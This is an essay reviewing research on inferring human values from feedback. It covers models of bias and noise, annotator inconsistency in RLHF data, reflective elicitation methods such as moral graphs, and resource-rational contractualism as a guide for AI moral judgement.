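*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that a person's bias can add information about what they want if the system knows about the bias. The study used simulated people, because nobody can look up a real person's true values to check whether a system has inferred them correctly.

Their rational simulated person plans with the Bellman equation, the standard formula for choosing actions whose effects play out over time:

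V(s) = max E[r + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the value of situation s, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the next situation. E is the average over possible outcomes, max picks the action with the highest average, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Chan and colleagues produced each bias by changing one part of the equation. Replacing the maximum with a softer version gives the noisy-rational model. Exaggerating the chances of good outcomes gives optimism. Lowering γ, or stopping the calculation after a few steps, gives short-sightedness.

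One of their examples is a walk across a frozen lake with a hole in it and two prizes. The larger prize is worth 4, and the smaller one is worth either 1 or nothing. A rational person always takes the detour round the hole to the larger prize, so her route doesn't show whether the smaller prize is worth anything to her. A short-sighted person, who plans only five steps ahead, goes for the smaller prize if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth nothing. An observer who knows she is short-sighted can therefore tell from her route whether she values the smaller prize.

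The same walk misleads anyone who assumes she is noisy-rational. If she walks to the prize she can see, they will naturally infer that the distant prize can't be worth much more, when in fact she never considered it when planning. Suppose a system starts out thinking the distant prize is equally likely to be far better or about as good. It assumes that a noisy-rational person would pass up a far better prize 2% of the time and an equally good one 50% of the time. After seeing one such walk, it puts a 96% probability on the prizes being about equal, and after two walks 99.8%. If the distant prize is actually far better, the system's beliefs are now less accurate than they were before it saw either walk.

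In Chan and colleagues' simulations of randomly generated environments, seven of the eight departures from rationality they tried, including random noise, could make people's values easier to infer than perfect rationality did, given enough data and the right strength of bias. Noise helps because a perfectly rational person picks the better option whether it is slightly or vastly better, while a noisy person's mistakes show how close the options are.

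A simulated driving task gave a similar result. The system had to work out which of four sets of preferences a driver had from how she merged into traffic. When she planned seven steps ahead, she drove in much the same way whatever her preferences were, and the system typically gave the true set a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. When she planned only three steps ahead, a strong enough preference for speed made her swerve off the road to overtake, and that probability rose to about 50%.

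Those results assume that the system knows the bias. When it assumed noisy rationality instead, its inferences got much worse, and the damage was far larger than the differences between correctly modelled biases. In some cases, the system would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. But a rough model of the bias often beat the noise assumption. A model with the right type of bias at the wrong strength usually helped, and even confusing one form of short-sightedness with another did less harm than assuming noise.

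This is the best evidence that modelling the process is worthwhile, but it probably overstates the case a little. The noisy-rational model in these comparisons had a fixed β of 10, which may have caused some of the damage, since fitting β helped with short-sighted people in Ghosal and colleagues' tests. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that benefiting from a bias, rather than just avoiding the harm of ignoring it, still requires a precise model of it. Planning a route is also very different from judging a moral question, where there is no agreed list of biases to choose from.

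### Mistakes that repeat

A method can also allow for systematic error without a theory of its cause. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) starts from the observation that people tend to repeat themselves. In its example, a commuter has three routes to work and has taken route A four days running, although route B is the shortest. A noisy-rational model that is already given her only goal, getting to work quickly, still predicts route B for the fifth day because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones.

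Laidlaw and Dragan assume instead that people choose a policy, meaning a whole way of acting across situations, with probability

p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

where π is a policy and J(π) is the total reward a person can expect from following it. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, as before, but the person then sticks with the one she has. Each action is evidence about her policy, and so about what she will do next.

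A simplified version with two routes shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance of taking route A is 27%. If the commuter chooses afresh every morning, the chance that she takes it four times in a row is about 0.5%, and the chance that she takes it on the fifth day is still 27%. If she chooses once and keeps to that route, the chance of four in a row is 27%, and the system can then predict with certainty that she will take it on the fifth day.

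Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the noisy-rational model predicted people's next moves no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people's games, although it needed no such recordings and adapted to each player within a game lasting less than three minutes. It also led to better artificial teammates in tests with a simulated human player. But oddly, teammates that could remember what their partner had done were not much better than those that couldn't, so the gain in teamwork didn't clearly come from adapting to individuals.

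Forty choices by one annotator may not be forty independent pieces of evidence. If she always prefers the longer answer, the standard model treats each choice as fresh support for longer answers, when all forty may reflect a single habit. But the commuter example works only because the system is given the commuter's goal. Without it, four mornings on route A might simply mean that the commuter likes the view. Laidlaw and Dragan left learning people's goals to future work, though they argue that a model that can't predict behaviour when the goal is known is unlikely to infer the goal from behaviour.

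### Which cases seem alike

A method that learns from judgements also has to determine which other cases each judgement applies to. If someone condemns stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, that is probably evidence of how they would judge refusing to pay a taxi driver. But a system that groups cases by their wording might place refusing to pay the driver closer to refusing to play golf than to stealing. On Cushman's account, people's verdicts depend on details such as who used force on whom, so a system that doesn't pick out those details will extend the verdicts to the wrong cases.

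Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a system learns human values better when its judgements of which cases are similar match people's. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, including the theft of the quarter and the unpaid taxi. Half of their 400 participants rated how similar pairs of actions were, and the other half rated the actions on morality or one of nine other qualities, such as fairness and loyalty. They then had 20 language models rate the similarity of the same pairs, and the models' ratings correlated only modestly with people's (0.06 to 0.40).

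Each set of similarities was given to a simple learning program, which had 1,000 turns to learn from feedback on 25 of the actions. It then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback. Programs with more human-like similarities tended to choose actions that people rated as more moral. The correlation was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on the new actions, so human-like similarities were more useful when the program had to generalise.

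A control experiment shows how much the choice of similarity measure can matter. With the same feedback, the program chose about 18 immoral actions in 1,000 turns on the new set when it used people's own similarity ratings. It chose about 438 when it treated actions as similar if their descriptions were about the same length.

This result applies less to today's chatbots than to systems that start with little moral knowledge. When Wynn and colleagues gave a text version of the task to nine chat models, even the worst averaged fewer than three immoral choices per run, presumably because its developers had already trained it heavily on human preferences.

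The benefit also depends on people seeing the cases in roughly the same way. Human-like similarities didn't help the program predict how difficult people would find the new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty varies so much from person to person, and suggest matching a system to one person's judgements of similarity instead. Moral questions could pose the same problem wherever people disagree about what a case resembles. For example, one annotator may think that keeping bad news from a dying man is like lying to him, while another thinks it is like sparing him pain.

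## The view that judgements must be improved before they are learned

The noisy-rational and process-based views take people's answers as given and look for a better way to interpret them. Other researchers think the answers themselves are often the problem. If an annotator had no view, misread the question or made up her mind from its wording, no feedback model can recover her values from her answer. On this view, developers should change how they ask questions before they change how they model the answers.

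### Answers with no preference behind them

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes this argument from sixty years of survey research. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were so weakly related that many people seemed to have had no opinion. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

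A constructed preference is less empty, because the person forms it from whatever considerations seem relevant when asked. That is why people choose differently when told a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when told it has a "10% mortality rate".

Standard RLHF assumes that an annotator has a preference and that the task captures it. Ghafouri and colleagues think developers should check both before they argue about how to combine people's answers. They sort annotations into four categories:

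| Category | What happened | How to detect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no preference but had to answer | Ask the same question again later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | She built a preference from whatever stood out | Ask the same thing in different words | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | She misunderstood the scale or didn't read properly | Change the order of the options, and look for ratings that make no sense | Fix the task or screen annotators |
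| Genuine preference | She has a view, though perhaps not a settled one | Check that her answers agree across times, wordings and related questions | Train on it, and preserve disagreement |

Ghafouri and colleagues measure consistency over time as the share of repeated questions that an annotator answers the same way. In the example of the dying father, the people who tossed a coin would score about 0.5 and the firm supporters close to 1.

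Repeating questions doesn't have to cost much. For a project with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated questions per annotator, with at least 20 other questions between each one and its repeat so that people don't remember their first answer.

But someone who has thought hard about the father and feels torn could switch answers as often as someone who doesn't care, and so get the same low score. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical, and they use the content of the question to tell them apart.

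A high consistency score can also mislead. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Both would pass every consistency test, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values even though they are answering different questions. Detecting this requires comparing how groups respond to many items, or asking people in interviews what they thought the question meant.

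Defenders of the noisy-rational model can reply that a richer version, with separate parameters for each annotator and each question, could handle all of this. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, and that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference that is worth training on. But they argue that the categories need different remedies, and a single noise term doesn't distinguish them. Fitting the extra parameters would still require much the same repeated questions, so both sides have a reason to ask them.

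### How often people contradict themselves

Most preference datasets can't support these tests, because people rarely rate the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that could.

In PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers in conversation. The researchers compared pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of 15 points or more on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. They found such gaps in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). A wider pool of pairs in their robustness checks gives 55%, so the estimate depends heavily on which pairs count as the same question. Both the prompt and the answer were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In the others, people may have been responding to real differences between the answers.

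The researchers kept only the cases where the same model had written both answers, and sorted the remaining 44 by hand. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

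These proportions are weak evidence about moral feedback. All 25 non-attitudes concerned factual questions or small talk such as greetings and thanks, and the researchers called them non-attitudes mainly because nobody could plausibly have a preference about such things. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine. So PRISM provides almost no evidence that people answer moral questions without any view, and only a little evidence that they construct their views as they answer.

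The other dataset, *PluriHarms*, is closer to the subject. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out seven pairs of similar requests and judged that three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words. On those three pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two requests.

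Two of the three pairs show that averaging can remove some kinds of inconsistency but not others. One pair was two wordings of a question about how a security researcher would take an app apart to find its weaknesses. About 22% of annotators gave the two wordings ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were nearly the same, at 48.2 and 49.3, because people erred in both directions. The other pair was about how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety controls. The share of large gaps was similar, at 24%, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so a 15-point shift remained after averaging.

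That shift is evidence of systematic error only if the reactor requests were equivalent. A single researcher judged that they were, and a reasonable person might think that "ignoring alarms" makes the first request worse.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that 35.7% of all the PluriHarms comparisons were inconsistent. This figure is too high because it includes every gap of 15 points, even on the four pairs where the researchers thought one request was worse than the other. For example, people rated a request for pupils' personal details 23 points higher, on average, than one about how a school records grades, as the researchers expected. When the researchers counted only large gaps on equivalent pairs and clear reversals on the rest, the figure was 11.6%.

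### Whom a filter removes

The most striking claim in the paper is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests, and moves average ratings by about 13 points in 100. If so, developers who keep those annotators could be training on seriously distorted data. But the filter doesn't use repeated questions. It uses a ratio:

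inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of random groups of her ratings

A theme is a type of harm, such as self-harm, and each random group has as many ratings as the theme. A ratio well below 1 means her ratings vary less within a theme than across requests in general. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

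Suppose two annotators rate five requests about self-harm, ranging from a question about prevention to a request for methods. The first gives 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, a variance of 10. The second gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of how dangerous the requests are, a variance of 800. If random groups of each person's ratings also have an average variance of 800, the ratio of the two variances is about 0.01 for the first annotator and 1 for the second. The second annotator therefore looks as if she answered at random, even though she made finer distinctions.

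This is a serious concern for PluriHarms in particular, because Li and colleagues chose requests that ran from benign to harmful, with most near the middle. A careful reader would have good reason to rate requests on the same theme differently.

The headline numbers also need correcting. The 13-point figure (13.19 before rounding) is the gap in average rating between the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To get majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per request and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". The verdict differed from the one obtained by drawing from everyone for 17 of the 150 requests when they drew only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the other half. The filter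 therefore changed 11.3% of verdicts. Adding the two counts gives 18.7%, which is probably the source of the published figure, though the paper doesn't show the calculation.

Even 11.3% is hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how many verdicts would flip after dropping a random half of the annotators. When opinion is close, the majority verdict of five people often depends on who is on the panel. If 45% of people think a request is harmful, a panel of five will call it harmful 41% of the time. If 55% think so, the panel will call it harmful 59% of the time.

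The filter doesn't seem to single out minorities or any other social group. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, as did the less consistent half, which might suggest that the filter would mostly exclude those groups. But when Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the ratio from education, politics, sex and other traits, they found almost no relationship, though with 97 annotators they couldn't rule out small effects.

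The filter singles out a point of view. The correlation between a person's ratio and her average harm rating was −0.65, so it mostly removes people who find fewer requests harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as inconsistency that leans in a permissive direction, but it could equally be that people who think many requests are harmless are drawing distinctions within a theme. A model trained on the remaining annotators would probably refuse more requests, and nobody would have shown that the excluded people were careless. A filter based on repeated questions would be much easier to defend. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

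### Reflecting before answering

Filtering improves a dataset by discarding people. The more ambitious proposals keep everyone and help them to give better answers.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system that learns what one person means by a value such as respect. The system first groups recorded examples of an agent's behaviour and shows the user a typical one from each group, so that she sees a varied set. She says whether each is respectful and why. A language model then guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she might consider. If this changes her mind, she revises her answers.

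The system then looks for cases it is unsure about. Given the whole conversation, the language model assigns probabilities to the labels "respectful" and "disrespectful" for a new example, and its uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

U is 0.9 when the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.1 when they are 0.95 and 0.05. The user explains her view of the most uncertain example, and her explanation is added to the conversation. The language model then judges new cases for her by reading the conversation, using her written reasons instead of a fitted score.

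Twenty-one people at the University of Waterloo used the system to judge an agent that picked apples among other agents' orchards. Blair and colleagues compared the system with a version that got examples and explanations but had no reflective dialogue. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing scores 50%. The system scored 68% with the dialogue and 59% without it. In a second study, nine people judged Moral Machine dilemmas, and accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. The second gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 27 points.

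The conversations showed much that a choice alone would have hidden. In the apple study, participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair used the same set. One person cared only whether the agent stayed in its own part of the grid, while three others used seven features each. Most participants combined features using conditions and priorities, which a weighted sum like the Moral Machine system's can't easily represent.

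This variety affected which method worked best. On the apple task, a small neural network trained on 30 labels from one person reached 59%, but one trained on everyone's labels reached only 48%, no better than guessing. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, where people agreed more, the same kind of network reached 79% with one person's 30 labels and 77% with everyone's. Both beat the reflective system's 65%, although that system had learned from only six examples per person. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and a current model might well make better use of the conversations.

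It is also unclear how much of the gain came from reflection. Only 7 of the 21 people in the first study, and 1 of the 9 in the second, revised their answers. For most participants, the dialogue probably helped mainly by giving the language model a fuller account of views they already had, which is useful but does not improve the judgements themselves.

The variety in people's labels also doesn't show whether they disagreed about values. Blair and colleagues think it reflects real differences in how people interpret respect. But if some participants took "respectful" to mean keeping off other people's land and others took it to mean being considerate, they could agree about how the agent should behave and still label it differently. A personal reward model would be the right response if they disagreed about the behaviour, but if they disagreed about the word, it would be better to ask a clearer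 question.

### Asking which value is wiser

A personal model of respect isn't enough to decide how a chatbot should behave for everyone. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to improve judgements and combine them in one process. They were dissatisfied with earlier attempts to write a constitution by public vote, which had produced principles such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". People can endorse such statements without any particular behaviour in mind, and Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that many endorsements of abstract principles are non-attitudes.

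In moral graph elicitation, a participant chooses a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviews the participant about what to consider in answering it. If the participant offers a slogan, the chatbot asks about a time they made a similar choice, or about someone they admire, and what they or that person paid attention to.

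The result is a values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Only considerations that matter in themselves belong on it. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend needs it to be open, but she values a place that allows an intimate conversation. Someone who began with tradition and authority might end up with a card about helping the girl find people in her life with more experience.

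To connect the cards, GPT-4 writes short stories about people who used to act on one value and now act on another. In one, a character who wanted to instil discipline realises that the real aim was growth and a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is often a better way to reach it. If most participants say the character became wiser, the graph gets a link from the first value to the second for that context. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. This can happen because the wiser value clarifies what was important in the other or balances it with something else.

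The researchers rank the values with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed for ranking web pages, which gives more credit for a link from a highly ranked value. If B links to A and A links to D, the standard formula scores B, A and D in the ratio 1 : 1.85 : 2.57. D benefits from the judgement that A is wiser than B, even if nobody has compared D with B. The method therefore assumes that "wiser than" is transitive, which the researchers say needs more testing.

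They tried the process on a representative sample of 500 Americans, with questions about abortion, a child who refuses to do his homework, and the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% completed a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small loop in which the links contradicted each other. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was in a fair position, whether or not it won.

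Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped that the process would find expertise without anyone choosing the experts. The evidence for this is encouraging but limited to one example, abortion. They identified 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered one. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes.

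They also found that participants were as likely to approve of values from other questions (38.3%) as of values from their own (38.2%), and took this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations. Many cards may instead be so broad that they seem wise in almost any situation. Nobody had yet trained a model on the graph, so the study shows that people liked the process and its output, but not that training on the graph would produce a better chatbot.

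### Starting from intuitions

Both of these methods try to get beyond a person's first reaction. Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, think first reactions are the right place to start, provided researchers choose and check them carefully. They argue that letting experts choose an AI's values would overlook the variety of moral views in society, while following majority preferences would preserve society's prejudices. They want public input followed by critical scrutiny.

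Cecchini and colleagues define a moral intuition as a moral judgement that a person makes quickly and without effort, and holds with considerable confidence. Confidence separates it from a guess. Most of the non-attitudes that worry Ghafouri and colleagues would presumably not count as intuitions, though a rating from 0 to 100 doesn't show how sure the person was. Intuitions can be about single cases, such as torturing a cat for fun, or about general principles, such as that AI should minimise discrimination. Cecchini and colleagues want to collect both kinds, because principles are vague without cases and people disagree more about cases.

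Researchers would collect the intuitions mainly through controlled experiments, which can exclude distracting influences better than online surveys. They would then filter the intuitions to reduce cognitive and social biases. Next, people would have to justify the remaining intuitions to one another, which turns an unspoken reaction into an explicit view of how an AI system should cooperate with people. This is meant to correct further biases and make the intuitions easier to combine. Any disagreements that still remain count as reasonable and are left to public debate and political decision-making.

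The proposal is a research agenda with no results yet. Its hardest step is the filter. Suppose the hurried annotator feels strongly and immediately that telling the dying father would be cruel. Her reaction counts as an intuition, but to decide whether to keep it, researchers have to know whether it reflects a bias against delivering bad news or moral insight into what he needs. They could test whether irrelevant details change it, as Ghafouri and colleagues do with wording, but only if they already know which details are irrelevant.

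Cecchini and colleagues record a person's intuition before any discussion begins, so later argument can challenge it without replacing the record of what the person first thought. In Blair and colleagues' studies, by contrast, the only labels available for testing came after the dialogue.

### Does reflection find values or make them?

That order matters because a conversation meant to uncover someone's view can also change it. Five participants in the apple study revised or reconsidered their idea of respect after the system suggested features they hadn't mentioned. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection. But the system was then tested on predicting labels that its own suggestions had influenced, which could make it look more accurate than it was.

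A transcript from the moral graph study shows a stronger kind of influence. A participant began by calling abortion murder. After several questions about her faith, the chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She agreed to it only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone. She still refused. It then asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians". The card has no such condition, and the graph it belongs to is meant to guide a model that talks to everybody. The process replaced her view about which religion is true with one she didn't hold, about respecting each user's religion, which is much easier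 to reconcile with other people's values.

The links between cards have a similar weakness. GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each change of values would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants who agreed may have been recognising a wiser value or responding to a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how far a convincing story could sway people, and suggest using accounts of real changes of mind instead.

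Defenders of reflection can reasonably reply that if people construct their preferences when asked, there may be no existing preference for the dialogue to corrupt. A quick comparison also leads people to construct a preference, from the wording and whatever comes to mind in thirty seconds, so a method can't avoid influencing people just by asking them less. Most people would rather be represented by a preference they formed over ten minutes of thinking about reactor safety than by one they formed from the phrase "ignoring alarms". Whether reflective judgements deserve more authority in general is a separate question.

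A different worry is rationalisation, in which a person may reach her verdict by intuition and then find reasons that had nothing to do with it. In experiments on choice blindness, people have defended choices they never made. A system that learned from such reasons would extend her judgement to the wrong cases. Blair and colleagues' results count against the extreme version of this worry, because reasons with no connection to people's verdicts shouldn't have helped to predict later ones. But the reasons may have helped partly because participants felt bound to follow the rules they had just stated. One of the nine participants in the Moral Machine study admitted to deciding several hard cases by "first instinct" or "vibes", which no record of reasons would capture.

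Asking people again a week later would show whether they still hold the views they formed in the dialogue, but not what led them to those views. Suppose developers randomly divide annotators into two groups before asking about the dying father. The chatbot invites one group to consider his wish to settle his affairs, and the other to consider his wish for peace. If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second favour telling him, and everyone gives the same answer a week later, both groups would pass the test for genuine preferences. Developers who had run only one version of the dialogue would see a stable majority and have no reason to suspect that their question had produced it.

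## The view that moral judgement approximates agreement

Stability can't show which of those two groups of annotators judged better. Contractualism, a family of moral theories, offers an outside standard by which an act is right if the people it affects would agree to it under fair conditions. The daughter can't apply this standard directly by asking her father whether he would want to know that the business had failed, because the question would give the news away. She can only imagine what he would say, or follow a rule such as "don't deceive your family".

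According to resource-rational contractualism, people make many moral judgements in one of these ways. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time, information and effort. The psychologist Sydney Levine has developed the theory with several groups of co-authors, as an account of how people make moral judgements and a proposal for how AI systems should make them.

### Shortcuts to an agreement

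*Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, starts from the idea that morality exists to settle conflicts of interest between people whose choices affect one another. Ideally, everyone affected would talk until they found an arrangement that left each of them better off. This is usually impractical, so people save effort. They can imagine the conversation or remember how similar ones ended. They can also settle many cases at once by fixing how much each person's welfare counts or by adopting a rule about a type of action.

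| What people settle | By talking | By imagining the talk | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| This case only | Two neighbours negotiate | Virtual bargaining: "What would she say if I could ask her?" | A precedent from a similar case |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A health agency sets priorities | Implied valuation: "Would this make her feel I value her too little?" | An earlier understanding, such as treating each child's wishes equally |
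| A rule for a type of action | A legislature debates a law | Universalisation: "What if everyone felt free to do that?" | A familiar rule, such as "don't steal" |

Negotiating the individual case comes closest to the ideal but takes the most effort, while applying a remembered rule takes the least. Levine and colleagues predict that people will put in more effort when a case is unusual, when the stakes are high, or when they suspect they would personally gain from a new negotiation.

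In dual-process theory, moral rules and welfare calculations come from competing processes. Levine and colleagues treat many rules and many calculations as ways of estimating the same thing, the agreement the parties would reach. On this view, when a rule and a calculation conflict, at least one estimate is wrong, and thinking harder about what the parties would accept could resolve the conflict.

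Levine and colleagues also disagree with Greene and others about what rules approximate. Greene and others have argued that rules approximate the greatest total welfare with little effort. Levine and colleagues think rules approximate mutual benefit, which can be quite different. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second produces the largest total, $20, but the first would never agree to it. Bargaining theory predicts five each, for a total of $15, which is probably closer to what most people would call fair. Similarly, people generally think a promise binds them until the other person releases them, even if breaking it would do slightly more good overall.

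The theory also suggests a different reason why the hurried annotator might change her answer if she had more time. She would be estimating the same agreement more accurately. The extra time should therefore matter mainly in unusual cases, because in ordinary ones the rule she remembers should already be close enough.

### Imagined bargaining

In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested virtual bargaining with an odd story, so that people couldn't answer from memory. A rich stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the front door blue, spilling bleach on the lawn or demolishing the house. Each of 360 participants saw one offer and judged ten kinds of damage. The offers ran from $100 to $1 million, and in one version the stranger threatened Hank's son instead of offering money. Another 100 people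 estimated how much Hank would want before letting someone do the same things to his own property.

More people approved as the offer rose, and fewer approved as the compensation an owner would want rose. If they had simply applied the rule against damaging other people's property, the size of the offer wouldn't have mattered. Someone who just added up gains and losses would show the same pattern, so the researchers also asked how much Hank should give the neighbour. Many people said half the money. Others named sums that tracked what an owner would want, as one would expect if they were working out the price of the neighbour's agreement.

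A second story tested two other explanations, welfare maximisation and sympathy. A stranger offers Hank $1 million to paint the house of Steve, who was picked from the phone book and whom Hank can't contact. Hank has also read about Carol, whose house was painted by accident. Someone maximising total welfare would tell Hank to give the money to charity, and someone moved only by sympathy would treat Steve and Carol alike. Of 163 participants, 42.3% said Hank should accept and pay Steve alone. About 10% said he should pay both, 1.8% said he should give the money to charity, and nobody said he should pay Carol alone.

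The researchers then described the neighbour either as "very reasonable" and likely to agree, or as likely to refuse even a deal that benefited him. Participants were more likely to say that Hank should accept and share the money when the neighbour was described as reasonable. The difference was borderline among the first 145 people but clear when the researchers repeated the study with 582 more. So people care what the particular owner would accept. The study is weaker evidence that they imagine a negotiation, because the story told them the likely outcome.

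Many participants showed no sign of bargaining. In the first study, 59.7% judged every case they saw unacceptable, and in the second, 41.7% said Hank should turn the stranger away. The stories were designed to bring out agreement-based thinking, so such thinking may be less common in everyday judgement.

A person imagining a bargain can also misjudge what the other side would accept. Levine and colleagues point out that Hank might persuade himself that his neighbour never liked that lawn anyway. Even an honest person can make this mistake, and the risk grows with the number of people whose wishes she has to guess.

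### What if everyone felt free to do that?

It is hard to imagine negotiating with a whole town, so for larger groups people may ask a simpler question, such as what would happen if everyone did the same. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied this reasoning in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), using cases where an act is harmless if a few people do it but disastrous if many do.

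In the main story, twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens. If more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others aren't interested in catching more fish. In the other, they would all like to use the hook but hold back because they worry about the fish.

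John's act is equally harmless whether or not others want to use the hook, yet 76% of people found it acceptable when nobody else was interested and only 44% when everybody was (608 people took part, across this and similar stories). People might have inferred a social norm against the hook from the others' restraint, so another experiment kept the restraint the same and changed only the danger to the fish. When any number of people could use the hook safely, 93% accepted John's using it, compared with 51% when overuse would destroy the stock.

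The test is what would happen if everyone *felt free* to act, which is different from what would happen if everyone acted. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but everyone is already free to become one and few people want to. The researchers therefore compare a world in which nobody does the act with one in which everybody who wants to does it:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + b))

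U(0) is how well things go for the group if nobody acts, and U(n) is how well they go if all n interested people do. τ measures how strongly the difference between the two affects judgement, and b is a general leaning towards condemnation. With τ at 1 and b at 0, an act has a 12% chance of being judged acceptable if the group would be 2 points worse off when all the interested people did it, and a 73% chance if the group would be 1 point better off.

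This model has the same form as the noisy-rational model. It keeps the random error but changes what people compare. If the model scored John's act only by its actual results, the two versions of the first story would look identical, as the two trolley cases do when they are described only by deaths.

People also considered more than what John himself stood to lose. When he ran a tour boat and would lose nothing if the fish died out, 71% accepted a similar act in the low-interest version and 42% in the high-interest one. Children as young as four may also reason this way, according to an MIT News report on the study.

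But again, only a minority of participants universalised. When each participant judged the fishing case with several numbers of interested people, 55% always accepted John's act and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their verdict as the number changed, and their approval fell mostly where universal use would start to do harm. A single curve fitted to everyone's answers would show a moderate sensitivity to the number that most of these participants didn't have.

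### Choosing how hard to think

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should choose among the same methods. Their formula builds on a standard answer to the question of what rational bargainers would agree to, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It is the arrangement with the largest product of everyone's gains, each measured from what that person would have without an agreement. The system should choose the method m that maximises

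E[Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)]

Here xₘ is the arrangement that method m leads to, and Δu₁ to Δu_N are the gains of the N people affected. C measures the resources the method uses, including computing time and the effort of asking people what they want. E is the average over what the system doesn't know, such as how much each person would really gain.

Suppose one arrangement gives two people gains of 3 and 3, and another gives them 7 and 1. The products are 9 and 7, so multiplying the gains ranks the first higher, although the second has the larger sum (8 against 6). Multiplying favours arrangements that leave nobody with very little, and if anyone gains nothing, the product is zero. The method only makes sense when nobody loses, because two losses of 3 also multiply to 9.

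Suppose that following a rule leads to an arrangement with a product of 8, while imagined bargaining finds one with a product of 9. Suppose also that we subtract 0.5 for the thinking the rule requires and 2 for the thinking bargaining requires. The rule then scores 7.5 and bargaining scores 7, so the system should follow the rule. If both products were ten times larger and the deductions stayed the same, the rule would score 79.5 and bargaining 88, so the system should use imagined bargaining instead.

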